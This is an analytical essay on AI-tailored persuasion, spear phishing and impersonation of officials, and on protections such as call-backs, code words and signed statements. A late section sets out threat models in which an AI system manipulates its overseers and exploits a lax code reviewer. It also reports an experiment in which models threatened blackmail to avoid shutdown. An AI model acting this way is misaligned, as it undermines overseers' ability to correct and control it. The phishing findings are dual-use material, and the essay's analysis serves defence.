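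A year later, an experiment with live debates seemed to show the opposite. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each debated either GPT-4 or another person in writing for ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a person without it.

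Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that when the two opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812), not that it persuaded 81% more people. In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

The 81.2% also combines the effect of debating an AI with the effect of the personal facts. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a person's, though that difference was not significant. The facts therefore raised its odds by about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49). This gain was only just significant, and it rests on 150 debates of each kind. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the whole 81.2% as the gain from having personal data, and as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Its own experiment couldn't test that claim because it tailored every AI-written message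 in the same way.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and explanation of it, trained models on conversations that included personal data, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

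Personalisation had a real but very small effect. It added 0.43 percentage points on average (the true average is probably between 0.22 and 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added about five times as much, raising the effect of a conversation from 8.34 to 10.60 points. In two smaller studies reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

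### Why do the experiments disagree?

Having too little information about readers may have weakened some of the tailored messages, though it can't explain the pattern across these studies. Demographic facts reveal little about what someone thinks, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have filled the gaps with stereotypes that put readers off. But the 2025 experiment gave models the participants' own reasons for their views, and the gain was still tiny. The gain was larger in the debates, where models had only six facts about each person.

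A better explanation is that the generic messages were already good. Earlier research on political advertising found that very different people tend to respond to the same message in similar ways. If the best argument for sanctions on China is much the same for everyone, a model weakens its message by replacing that argument with one aimed at 50-year-old Methodists. People want different things from a weekend in Rome, such as nightlife or an empty church, so tailoring can help there. This may also explain the debate result. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully, whereas a model with more room can use all of them.

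The format of the exchange might also matter, since personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive in a debate but not in a single message. In the 2025 experiment, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but personalisation added little to those conversations too. A chatbot with no profile can still respond to what the person tells it, so the "generic" conversations were already partly tailored, and the experiment measured only the added effect of giving the chatbot information beforehand. Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from personalising one-off messages, although in theory a profile should be more useful there, as in a letter to a minister who won't write back.

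Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. The debate study's estimate of 81.2% has a margin of error from 26% to 161%, and small studies that happen to find large effects attract the most attention. When studies differ this much in size, the largest should count for most, and it found an effect close to zero, though *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) still describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting.

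That result applies to the models and methods of early 2025. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their experiment didn't rule out AI personalisation working, and said they expected later experiments to find some benefit. Newer models might make better use of a long record of one person's views, which none of these experiments provided.

### Persuading with more information

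Recent models can be very persuasive without relying on a profile of the person they are talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them, while the models were instructed to persuade by providing information. The models still changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

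AI models' advantage over human persuaders seems to come from how much information they can provide. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words after about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI lost its advantage over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Many of the human persuaders said they relied more on stories, questions or the other person's values than on facts, and they did no better than those who relied on facts.

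Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also agreed to take part and usually talked for about 14 minutes, which few people would do with a stranger trying to change their politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with a much weaker result.

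*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence that the conversations that changed opinions most also led to the most action, so a small effect of tailoring on opinions doesn't rule out a larger effect on what people do.

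### Emails that only need a click

A phishing email can work without changing anyone's views. If it mentions the reader's current project, that detail suggests that the sender belongs to the reader's organization. Personal details could therefore matter more in a phishing email than in an argument about NATO.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing. The share who clicked the link was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. The system found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and cost about four cents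 per email. The same work by hand took the researchers 34 minutes per person. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

These figures don't show that detailed knowledge of the target helps, though people often cite them as evidence for tailoring. Everyone in the human experts' group received the same email, an invitation to apply for research posts in any field, and it did as well as the AI emails that mentioned people's own work. Each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%. The experiment does show that AI can match a good human phisher at far lower cost.

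In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a better test, sending phishing emails to 7,741 university staff as part of the university's security training. Given only a person's email address, their system searched the web, wrote a profile and composed an email. These tailored emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.9% for generic ones. Emails tailored by hand had the highest rate, 24.2%, but writing 100 of them took almost 12 hours. According to *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the institute behind the study, participants knew in advance that they were taking part, so real attacks might get more clicks.

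The gap between 10.0% and 3.9% overstates the effect of tailoring, because the system could tailor emails only for people it could find online, while most of the generic emails went to people it couldn't find. Comparing click rates among people with similar amounts of public information is fairer.

| Public information found | Tailored by AI | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by people |
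|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A moderate amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not possible | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with a little or a moderate amount of public information about them, the tailored emails got about 1.7 times as many clicks as generic AI-written emails. This ratio is rough because few of the generic emails went to people in these groups, but the gain is far larger than any found in the large political experiments.

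The people with the most public information about them, a group that would include ministers, were the least likely to click on a tailored email. Czybik and colleagues found that their models paraphrased long profiles and lost the specific details that make an email convincing. But the researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware, and the success of the handwritten emails suggests that a better model could do much more with the same information.

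In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail. The first level named only the workplace, and the others added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project. The odds that people said they would click rose by 28% with each added level, so they roughly doubled from the first level to the last (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). If 20% of people said they would click on the least detailed email, about 34% would say the same of the most detailed.

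The participants knew that the emails were fake, so these figures don't predict how many people would click at work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also measured how suspicious emails looked instead of counting clicks, because attacking real targets raises ethical problems. Participants in the first of these studies said they trusted details that fitted their normal work and became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the message came through an odd channel. A colleague's name could be especially effective. The Fideuram fraudsters also relied on names that their target trusted.

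### Letters to legislators

The best-known experiment on how officials respond to AI-written messages dates from 2020. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent policy letters in 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half of the letters, and GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, wrote the rest. The letters covered six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing.

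Legislators answered letters written by AI almost as often as letters written by students. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports an overall gap in response rates of 2%, with no difference on three of the six issues. Some legislators said afterwards that they spot fake letters by the lack of local detail, or because their district is so small that they would recognise a real constituent's name. A current model could easily add local detail, but not a name the legislator already knows.

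This result shows that AI-written letters could get a legislator's office to spend time on a reply. It doesn't show whether the letters changed a view or a vote. In many offices, staff read and answer the mail, so the legislator may never have seen the letter. The study also didn't test personalisation, because it compared letters written by AI with letters written by people.

If AI-tailored messages succeed in persuading legislators, they could also become less effective, because legislators who suspect that AI wrote their mail may stop treating it as a sign of what voters want. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study such reactions in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*.

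Other field experiments, without AI, have shown that information can change what officials do. In New Mexico in 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters about an upcoming vote on state spending and gave some state representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives became more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. In Brazil, the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues told mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their towns about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

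Butler and Nickerson gave each New Mexico representative different figures, but they tailored the figures to the district and didn't need to know whether the representative was extraverted or cautious. Both experiments gave officials true and useful information, so they are evidence that a good briefing can work, but they don't show that an official is easy to manipulate.

### Would tailoring work on a minister?

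Most of the differences between a minister and the people in the persuasion experiments make her harder to persuade. Her staff read her letters first, so a message written to suit her temperament has to get past someone with a different temperament. Her staff can also check facts. The participants who talked to chatbots could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which helped models that persuade by making dozens of claims. And she already receives more information than she can read, much of it from lobbyists who know her personally. An AI-written letter would have to improve on the lobbyists' work, rather than on a generic message as in the experiments.

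A finance minister's expertise may protect her from persuasion less than we might expect. Among the general public, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 percentage points with people who knew a lot about an issue and 7.0 with people who knew little. But this comparison doesn't show how far either group moved, and even the well-informed participants probably knew less about taxation than she does.

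Prior commitments are probably a bigger obstacle. In the debate study, GPT-4 with personal facts had a smaller and no longer statistically significant advantage on topics where people hold strong opinions. A minister may also be bound by a manifesto, a coalition agreement or a promise to a colleague. Even if a letter convinced her, she might vote the other way.

However, the experiments may underestimate what a skilled lobbyist could do with a good profile. They changed only the argument for a request, whereas a lobbyist can also change the request itself. If a senator opposes a bill because it would hurt dairy farmers, exempting them may do more to win her support than any choice of words. To use a profile this way, the lobbyist needs it to predict what the senator would accept, rather than describe her personality.

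No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of officials who were sent AI-written messages tailored to them personally with those of officials who were sent generic ones. GoLaxy's files contain no such test either. State legislators would be the obvious subjects, because there are thousands of them and their votes are public.

A small effect of tailoring would be almost impossible to detect among legislators. Suppose half of them would support a bill after reading a generic letter, and tailoring raises that share by one percentage point. A simple comparison would need nearly 80,000 legislators, about ten times the number of US state legislators, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the 7,000 who received the GPT-3 experiment's letters, researchers could reliably detect only an increase of more than three points. Testing central bank governors would be even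 harder, because each central bank has only one.

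## How could profiling or impersonating officials lead to a catastrophe?

The frauds and hoaxes known so far have cost money and embarrassed people. A catastrophe, such as a war, a banking collapse or the lasting loss of control over a dangerous technology, would require much more to go wrong. An impostor could deceive a leader during a crisis. A state or company could steer a few key officials over months. An AI system with aims of its own could exploit information about the people who oversee it.

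Each of these scenarios requires several conditions to hold at once. Five independent conditions that each hold half the time would all hold only about 3% of the time. In a crisis, though, the conditions tend to occur together, because the fear that makes a threat believable also makes people act before checking it.

### The call to Pakistan's president

On 26 November 2008 gunmen began a three-day attack on Mumbai, which India blamed on militants based in Pakistan. Two days later Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from an impostor who claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action. Reuters reported that Pakistan's air force then spent 24 hours on its highest alert.

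According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008), Pakistan's information minister said that the call came from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry, while Mukherjee called it a hoax. A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant’s hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that unnamed investigators said the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed over the murder of the journalist Daniel Pearl. They said that Sheikh, who had a secret mobile phone in his cell, had first rung Mukherjee's office posing as Zardari, and that Indian officials had started to check who he was. The investigators concluded that the call from the real ministry number was part of this check. If they were right, India's attempt to verify one fake call made another look genuine. The investigators also said that Sheikh had got through to Pakistan's army chief,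 but the country's military spokesman did not believe this.

The same caller tried to reach Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, but American checks stopped him. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* describes how Rice rang the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had called Zardari, which gave him the chance to deny it.

| Condition | Evidence |
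|---|---|
| An impostor reaches a leader during a crisis | Strong: Zardari in 2008, Poland's president in 2022 |
| The leader believes the caller | Strong: the same two cases |
| The leader changes a military decision before anyone checks | One case, the 2008 alert |
| The other side reacts before the mistake comes to light | No known case |
| The conflict grows too fast for anyone to stop it | No known case caused by a hoax |

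In November 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine, a missile landed in the Polish village of Przewodów. That night, President Andrzej Duda spoke to one foreign leader after another, and also to a prankster posing as Emmanuel Macron. Duda talked to him for seven and a half minutes and said that he didn't want a war with Russia and was being extremely careful. The caller was one of the pair known as Vovan and Lexus, who had already fooled Duda in 2020 by posing as the UN secretary-general. As far as we know, the call didn't change any decisions.

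Neither hoax needed AI. A voice clone would have made both callers more convincing, but a psychological profile would have added little in 2008, because the news from Mumbai had already made an Indian threat plausible.

### How armed forces authenticate orders

An impostor who rang the Pentagon in the American president's voice could not start a nuclear war. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and needs nobody's agreement to do it, but the order has to come with proof of identity. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, sets out the steps:

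1. The president gives a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit".
2. The centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, with the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons.
3. Launch crews take sealed cards from a safe and compare the codes on them with those in the message.
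4. For missiles on land, the two officers in each crew turn their keys together. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews, and two of them are enough to launch.

None of these steps relies on anyone recognising a voice. Ordinary military orders have less elaborate protection, but they normally pass down a chain of command over closed networks, so a pilot wouldn't accept orders from an unknown sender on WhatsApp.

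These checks confirm that an order came from the president, but they don't confirm that the president is right about what is happening. Knight-Boyle considers the American system strong against accidental or unauthorised launches, but says that preventing a launch based on a misunderstanding depends on people. The order that put Pakistan's air force on alert was presumably genuine too, but it was based on a false belief.

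Officials might have very little time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine perhaps 15. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. US land-based missiles can launch two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can recall them after launch.

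Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, worries that a deepfake could mislead the president in those minutes by making a Russian missile test look like the start of a war. Officials trying to confirm an attack would look at foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media as well as satellite data, and a deepfake could be among them.

But a deepfake alone would not produce a missile warning. The American system compares data from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from ground radars, which track the missile. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pressed the wrong button and warned the whole state of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to correct the message by text, but the military confirmed that it had detected no threat. The Congressional Research Service also reports the argument that a president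 would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack and could wait for better information.

A false message is probably more dangerous earlier in a crisis, when leaders are deciding whether to mobilise troops or put aircraft on alert. Those decisions don't require the codes that authenticate a nuclear launch order, and the other side can see the results and may respond to them. Drollette (2026), in *Introduction*, summarises three hypothetical scenarios by the analyst Herb Lin in which AI-generated material distorts leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence or confuses the signals that nuclear states send each other. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) states that deepfakes have already misled the leaders of nuclear powers. Its example is American and Pakistani leaders reacting to AI-generated images and sharing them online, which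 doesn't show that the images changed a military decision.

### Why leaders' calls are less protected

Only one person can give a launch order, and the few people who would receive it have rehearsed the procedure. But a president may hear from any of nearly 200 heads of government, or from their ministers and aides, often through an interpreter and usually without a code agreed in advance. Asking a foreign leader to prove who he is could also cause offence.

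*Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists about 20 successful hoax calls to leaders and senior politicians since 2003. Vovan and Lexus made most of them, and have long been accused of getting help from Russian intelligence, which they deny. But radio hosts in Miami fooled Hugo Chávez and Fidel Castro, apparently without any government's help. Walker suggests that leaders who meet at summits overestimate how well they know each other. Like the public record of fraud, the list leaves out failed attempts.

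A hoaxer can also gain credibility by going through real officials. In 2022 someone posing as an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a British government department, which forwarded the message to the defence ministry, and the defence secretary then spoke to a fake Ukrainian prime minister. In November 2026 a video circulated of a 17-minute call between the same pranksters and three OpenAI executives who work on national security, in which the impostor never showed a face. The pair told 红星新闻, in *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能* (2026), that they had posed as the head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service to a real Ukrainian official in San Francisco, who offered to arrange the meeting and did almost all the work.

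Leaders who use their own phones also bypass the staff who might catch a fake call. Fortune (2025) reports that Macron speaks to Volodymyr Zelensky and Donald Trump almost every day, and beSpacific's *The Secret History of Trump’s Private Cellphone* describes a phone number that Trump had shared very widely. Frequent calls offer some protection, since someone who talks to Macron every day is more likely to notice an impostor. Rival leaders have less of this protection because they speak less often, and a false threat from a rival could do the most damage.

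The same trick could work in a financial crisis. Suppose someone posing as a foreign counterpart calls a central bank governor at midnight and falsely tells her that a large bank won't open in the morning. If she stops payments to that bank, others may notice and withdraw their money, causing it to fail. No known hoax has done this. When Jerome Powell spoke to a fake Zelensky, the pranksters recorded the call but didn't change policy, and a governor can usually call the real counterpart back within minutes.

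### Tipping a divided committee

One deceived member rarely decides what a committee does, but a little influence can matter when the committee is evenly split. To cause a catastrophe this way, a state or company would need to find a small group that controls a decision with very large and lasting effects, and the vote would have to be close. The state or company would also need to know which members were undecided and what might persuade them, and its influence would have to last through months of advice from staff, colleagues and rival lobbyists.

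Imagine a committee of nine that decides by majority whether to allow exports of a dangerous technology. Three members will certainly vote yes, three will certainly vote no, and three are undecided. The exports go ahead if at least two of the undecided members vote yes. If each of them does so with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of approval = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

| What the influencer achieves | Chance of approval |
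|---|---|
| Nothing (all three undecided members at 50%) | 50% |
| One of them moves to 60% | 55% |
| All three move to 55% | 57.5% |
| All three move to 60% | 64.8% |
| All three move to 60%, but a firm supporter discovers the campaign and switches sides | 21.6% |

Making each of three people five percentage points more likely to vote the influencer's way therefore raises the influencer's chance of winning by 7.5 points. Over 20 such votes, the influencer would win about one and a half more. Nobody could detect this from the results, because luck alone would typically move the total by about two.

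The example assumes that the influencer has identified the undecided members correctly, that nobody is pushing them the other way, and that the committee can't delay the vote or amend the proposal. If there were already five firm supporters, the undecided members wouldn't matter. The example also assumes that members decide independently. If two of the undecided members always followed the third, raising the third's chance of voting yes to 60% would raise the chance of approval to 60%, so it can be valuable to know who listens to whom.

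In the biggest persuasion experiment, tailoring messages increased the shift in people's opinions by less than half a percentage point. If tailoring made each undecided member half a percentage point more likely to vote for approval, the chance of approval would rise only from 50% to 50.7%, and even that assumes officials' votes shift as much as the public's opinions. There is some evidence, mainly from the "flip scores" for American senators, that models can help to identify likely defectors, but none that a model has helped anyone to change an official's vote.

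Garely argues in *Has China cloned your congressman?* that a model of a politician only needs to give its user a slight advantage. An intelligence service could use it to rehearse a meeting or test which threat would make blackmail work. The committee example supports the point about slight advantages, but only for close votes. Garely was responding to Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman, who claimed that China already has a digital twin of every member of Congress. Garely acknowledges that Cammack offered no evidence.

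### Are there cheaper ways to influence officials?

Sceptics can point out that states have influenced officials for centuries without modelling them. In 2024 a jury convicted Robert Menendez, a former chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, of taking bribes, including gold bars, partly in return for helping Egypt. A state that hacks a minister's email can read her plans instead of predicting them. Compared with these methods, a model that might shift a vote by a point or two hardly seems worth building.

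However, a bribe leaves a money trail and a witness who may talk, while sending a minister well-chosen arguments is often legal. Modelling can also support older methods such as bribery, for example by helping to identify officials who may have debts and a grievance. It is cheap enough to try on hundreds of officials, and would be worth the cost if it worked on a few.

A stronger objection is that institutions limit what any one person can do. Staff, courts, party leaders and later votes can correct a single bad decision, and most catastrophes would need many people to go along. But someone trying to influence decisions can look for officials who can do more on their own, such as a regulator who signs licences alone, a chair who controls the agenda, or a minister with emergency powers.

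Officials also act under constraints that a profile may miss. If a senator has promised her vote to a colleague, a model built from her speeches can't account for that promise, though one that also used her private messages might.

### Why private material matters more

An official's public record shows mostly what she and her staff chose to release, often after she had made up her mind. Private drafts and messages can show which options she considered, whose advice she asked for and what she would settle for. Suppose a trade minister says in public that she will never lower the tariff on steel, but privately asks an aide how to explain a three-point cut to the steelworkers' union. A foreign negotiator who sees that message can tell she is considering a cut without needing a model of her personality.

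Private material would also help an impersonator. The impostor who posed as Susie Wiles made some people suspicious by asking questions about the president that Wiles should have been able to answer. Tests of digital twins also suggest this, since a person's earlier answer to a question predicted their next answer to it much better than a broad profile did.

### What officials tell their chatbots

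Officials and their staff now produce some of this private material in conversations with chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* describes legislators and aides using chatbots to write speeches, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. One congresswoman's office accidentally filed an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded". The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and about half are in use.

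Some staff have gone much further. One Republican aide exported years of text messages and all his phone contacts to a personal Claude account, and Claude built him a database of every reporter he had dealt with. A Democratic aide's office has been considering whether to give an AI tool the legislator's past statements so that it can write in the legislator's voice. That would be close to a digital twin, and the staff making it would be the people best placed to correct its mistakes.

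Draft legislation reveals different information. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, which congressional lawyers then have to fix. A chatbot may therefore process a proposal before the House's own lawyers do, and it may also process versions that the office abandoned. An outsider who collected every speech and vote would never see those abandoned versions.

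A provider, or anyone who breached its systems, could therefore hold a better record of some officials than any outside profiler. How much it holds depends on what people type, which accounts they use and how long the company keeps the conversations. OpenAI received about 90% of the House's spending on AI tools in the year to March 2026, according to *ChatGPT найчастіше використовують американські конгресмени* (Сизов, 2026). But this was only about $100,000, and the figures leave out free accounts and AI sold as part of larger software contracts, so they are weak evidence of where most of the conversations are.

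Impostors already ask officials for authentication codes. An attacker who obtained the code to an aide's chatbot account could see months of drafts without breaching the provider. Rules on chatbot use offer limited protection. House guidance bars staff from giving chatbots sensitive material such as constituents' details, but most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has stricter rules, which also ban uploading personal information about the senator.

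None of these reports describes a provider profiling a legislator or a thief obtaining the conversations. The records would also be hard to interpret and incomplete, because an aide's questions may reflect the aide's views, and some members, such as Representative Cleo Fields, don't use AI at all.

### An AI system that knows its overseers

A chatbot that drafts an official's questions also influences the official directly, through what it includes and leaves out. AI safety researchers have published threat models of what would happen if such a system had aims that its developers never intended. It would have a reason to influence the people who could stop it by retraining it, restricting its access or shutting it down.

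This could lead to a catastrophe only if the system had aims that conflicted with those of its overseers, knew enough about them to find a weakness, and could exploit that weakness without getting caught. The overseers would then have to give it more freedom than they should, and it would have to do great harm before anyone could take that freedom back.

The system could easily learn about its overseers, because it may work with them every day. Suppose a company requires one of its engineers to approve every change an AI system makes to its software. After a few months, the system could learn that one engineer reads every line, while another approves almost anything on a Friday afternoon. To slip in a harmful change, it would need to know who was on duty, but it wouldn't need anyone's personality scores.

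In experiments, models have also used personal information against an overseer. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. The models could learn from the emails that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair, and many threatened to expose it. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the result shows that models can behave this way but doesn't measure how often they would. The claim that manipulating an overseer could lead to a worldwide disaster rests on argument rather than experiment.

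An AI system could gain influence without anyone handing it a decision. An overseer might read a misleading summary, agree with it, and believe the judgment was entirely their own. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. That is probably right about launches, but it doesn't rule out this kind of influence.

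Overseers of an AI system have advantages that a human manipulator's target lacks. They can read the system's logs, ask a different model to check its work, and run the same test on a copy thousands of times. These advantages shrink if the overseers rely on that system to summarise the logs.

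## Which protections work, and against what?

The protection against impersonation with the best record is calling the supposed sender back on a number the target already had. This takes a few minutes and works as well against a human mimic or a forged letter as against a voice clone. Software that detects fakes is less reliable, and when fakes are rare, most of its alarms are false. Officials have much weaker protection against profiling, because most of the information a profiler needs is public for good reasons.

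### Calling back

A second-channel check confirms a request through a separate contact route that the target already trusted. It can stop impostors because they need the target to act before speaking to the real person. When Condoleezza Rice called the real Indian foreign minister in 2008, that one call exposed the hoax. The businessman in Singapore also learned the truth by contacting the real official, but only after he had paid. Nobody seems to have measured how often people make such a call in time, so the evidence is a handful of cases in which it worked.

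A call to verify a request has to go to the person who supposedly first made it. At Fideuram, the head of finance received the request from the bank's real chairman, who would have confirmed it because he believed the story himself. A call to Carlo Messina, the impersonated chief executive, would have exposed the fraud. The number should come from the target's own records, and the call should go through a different app or line from the request, because a criminal who has taken over a minister's account can answer any message sent to it.

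A check can also mislead people. If the investigators were right about the 2008 hoax, India's check on one fake call helped convince Pakistan that another was real. Anyone who calls to verify something should say so at once.

The main drawback of calling back to check a request is that it can be awkward. A junior secretary may not want to tell a minister that she doubts it is really him, and fraudsters make this harder by demanding secrecy. An organisation can reduce the awkwardness by requiring staff to call back about every unusual request, including the chief executive's, so that checking doesn't imply an accusation.

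### Code words and shared memories

Two people can agree on a code word in person and ask for it whenever a call seems odd. The FBI advised families to do this in December 2024. An impostor with a perfect voice clone still doesn't know the word and can't learn it from public footage. The person receiving the call should ask for the word without saying it, because an impostor who hears it can use it on someone else.

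Code words suit a family or a small private office better than a government. Thirty officials would need 435 words (30 × 29 ÷ 2) to give each pair its own, and a single word shared by all 30 would expose everyone if it leaked.

Asking a caller about a shared memory requires no preparation. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This is a single success, and an impostor who had read the two men's messages might have known the answer.

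### Second approvers and payment delays

Two-person approval prevents one deceived employee from sending money only if the second person has independent grounds for agreeing. The Fideuram fraudsters defeated it by contacting both people. The second approver needs to check the story at its source and confirm that the first approver really made the request.

Delaying a payment gives people time to have doubts. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to four working days when they have good reason to suspect fraud. Fideuram recovered all the money it sent to Hong Kong on the last day of the fraud but lost most of what it had sent earlier. This suggests that a two-day hold on first payments to new recipients could have saved a great deal of money.

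A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the payment. Fideuram was warned by a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money, and that bank would have had no reason to warn anyone while the money was on hold. Delays also hold up genuine urgent deals. They don't protect against an impostor who wants information, because a minister can't take back what she has already said.

### The Singapore police's advice

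After the fake meeting with Singapore's prime minister, the police recommended a "3A" method, in which people assess whether the source is trustworthy, analyse the video carefully, and authenticate it with verification tools (Shin Min Daily News, *Police release deepfake video footage and teach public the "3A Method"*, 2026).

Analysing the video is the weakest of these steps. Malay Mail reports that the signs of fakery police found included a partly hidden Zoom logo that didn't line up with the foreground. Unlike the victim, investigators could replay the footage to look for such signs. Victor Keong, a lecturer at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, told Shin Min Daily News that people under pressure on a live call will struggle to spot a fake from lip movements, blinking or lighting.

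Keong suggests judging the situation instead. Warning signs include a confidentiality agreement before any discussion, pressure to send money urgently, a free email service, and attempts to bypass official channels or stop the target from checking with the institution. He recommends that companies require two approvals and independent verification for large or unusual transfers, and that businesspeople who often deal with governments keep a verified list of official contacts.

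These signs closely match the Singapore and Fideuram frauds, and they are a good reason to call to verify the request. Genuine takeovers also involve urgency and confidentiality agreements, so a bank that treated every such request as a scam would turn away real business.

The table applies three protections to known cases. Its entries are judgments about what each protection would probably have done, except where they describe what actually happened.

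| Case | Call to the real person | Second approver | Software that detects synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | Would have exposed it | Useful only with an independent check | Might have flagged the video |
| Senator Cardin, 2024 | Would have exposed it | Not relevant | Might have flagged the live video |
| Fideuram, 2026 | Would have exposed it, if made to Messina | Failed | Useless against the text messages |
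| Singapore, 2026 | Exposed it, after payment | None involved | Might have flagged the video |
| Call to Pakistan's president, 2008 | The same caller failed with Rice | Not relevant | Useless against a human voice |

### Signing genuine statements

A press office can also prove which statements are real. It uses a secret digital key to sign each video or document. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one word or pixel has changed. Content Credentials, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, uses such signatures to attach a record of where a file came from and how it was edited.

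Signing works well against fakes published in an official's name, provided people look for the signature. In March 2022, a deepfake appeared to show Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering to Russia. Boháček and Farid attribute its quick exposure to its poor quality and to Zelensky's earlier warning to expect such a video (*Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, 2022). It still spread on social media and appeared briefly on Ukrainian television. A broadcaster that aired only signed videos would have rejected it.

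Signatures also help when people dismiss a real recording as fake, a problem researchers call the liar's dividend. Boháček and Farid mention baseless claims in 2022 that Joe Biden's video addresses were deepfakes made to hide that he was dead or incapacitated.

A missing signature proves very little as long as most genuine videos don't have one, and many websites remove the signed record attached to a file when someone uploads it. Anyone who steals the signing key can sign anything. Signing also does little to protect phone calls. An encrypted messaging app can confirm that a message came from the same device as before, but not who is holding the device. Users can also type any name they like to appear on the screen, which was all the Rubio impostor needed to do.

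### General deepfake detectors

Most detectors learn from many examples of real and fake recordings. They tend to do well on fakes like those in their training data and much worse on other kinds. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–2020, 2,116 teams competed for a million dollars, using more than 100,000 fake videos for training. The winning model classified 65% of unseen videos correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

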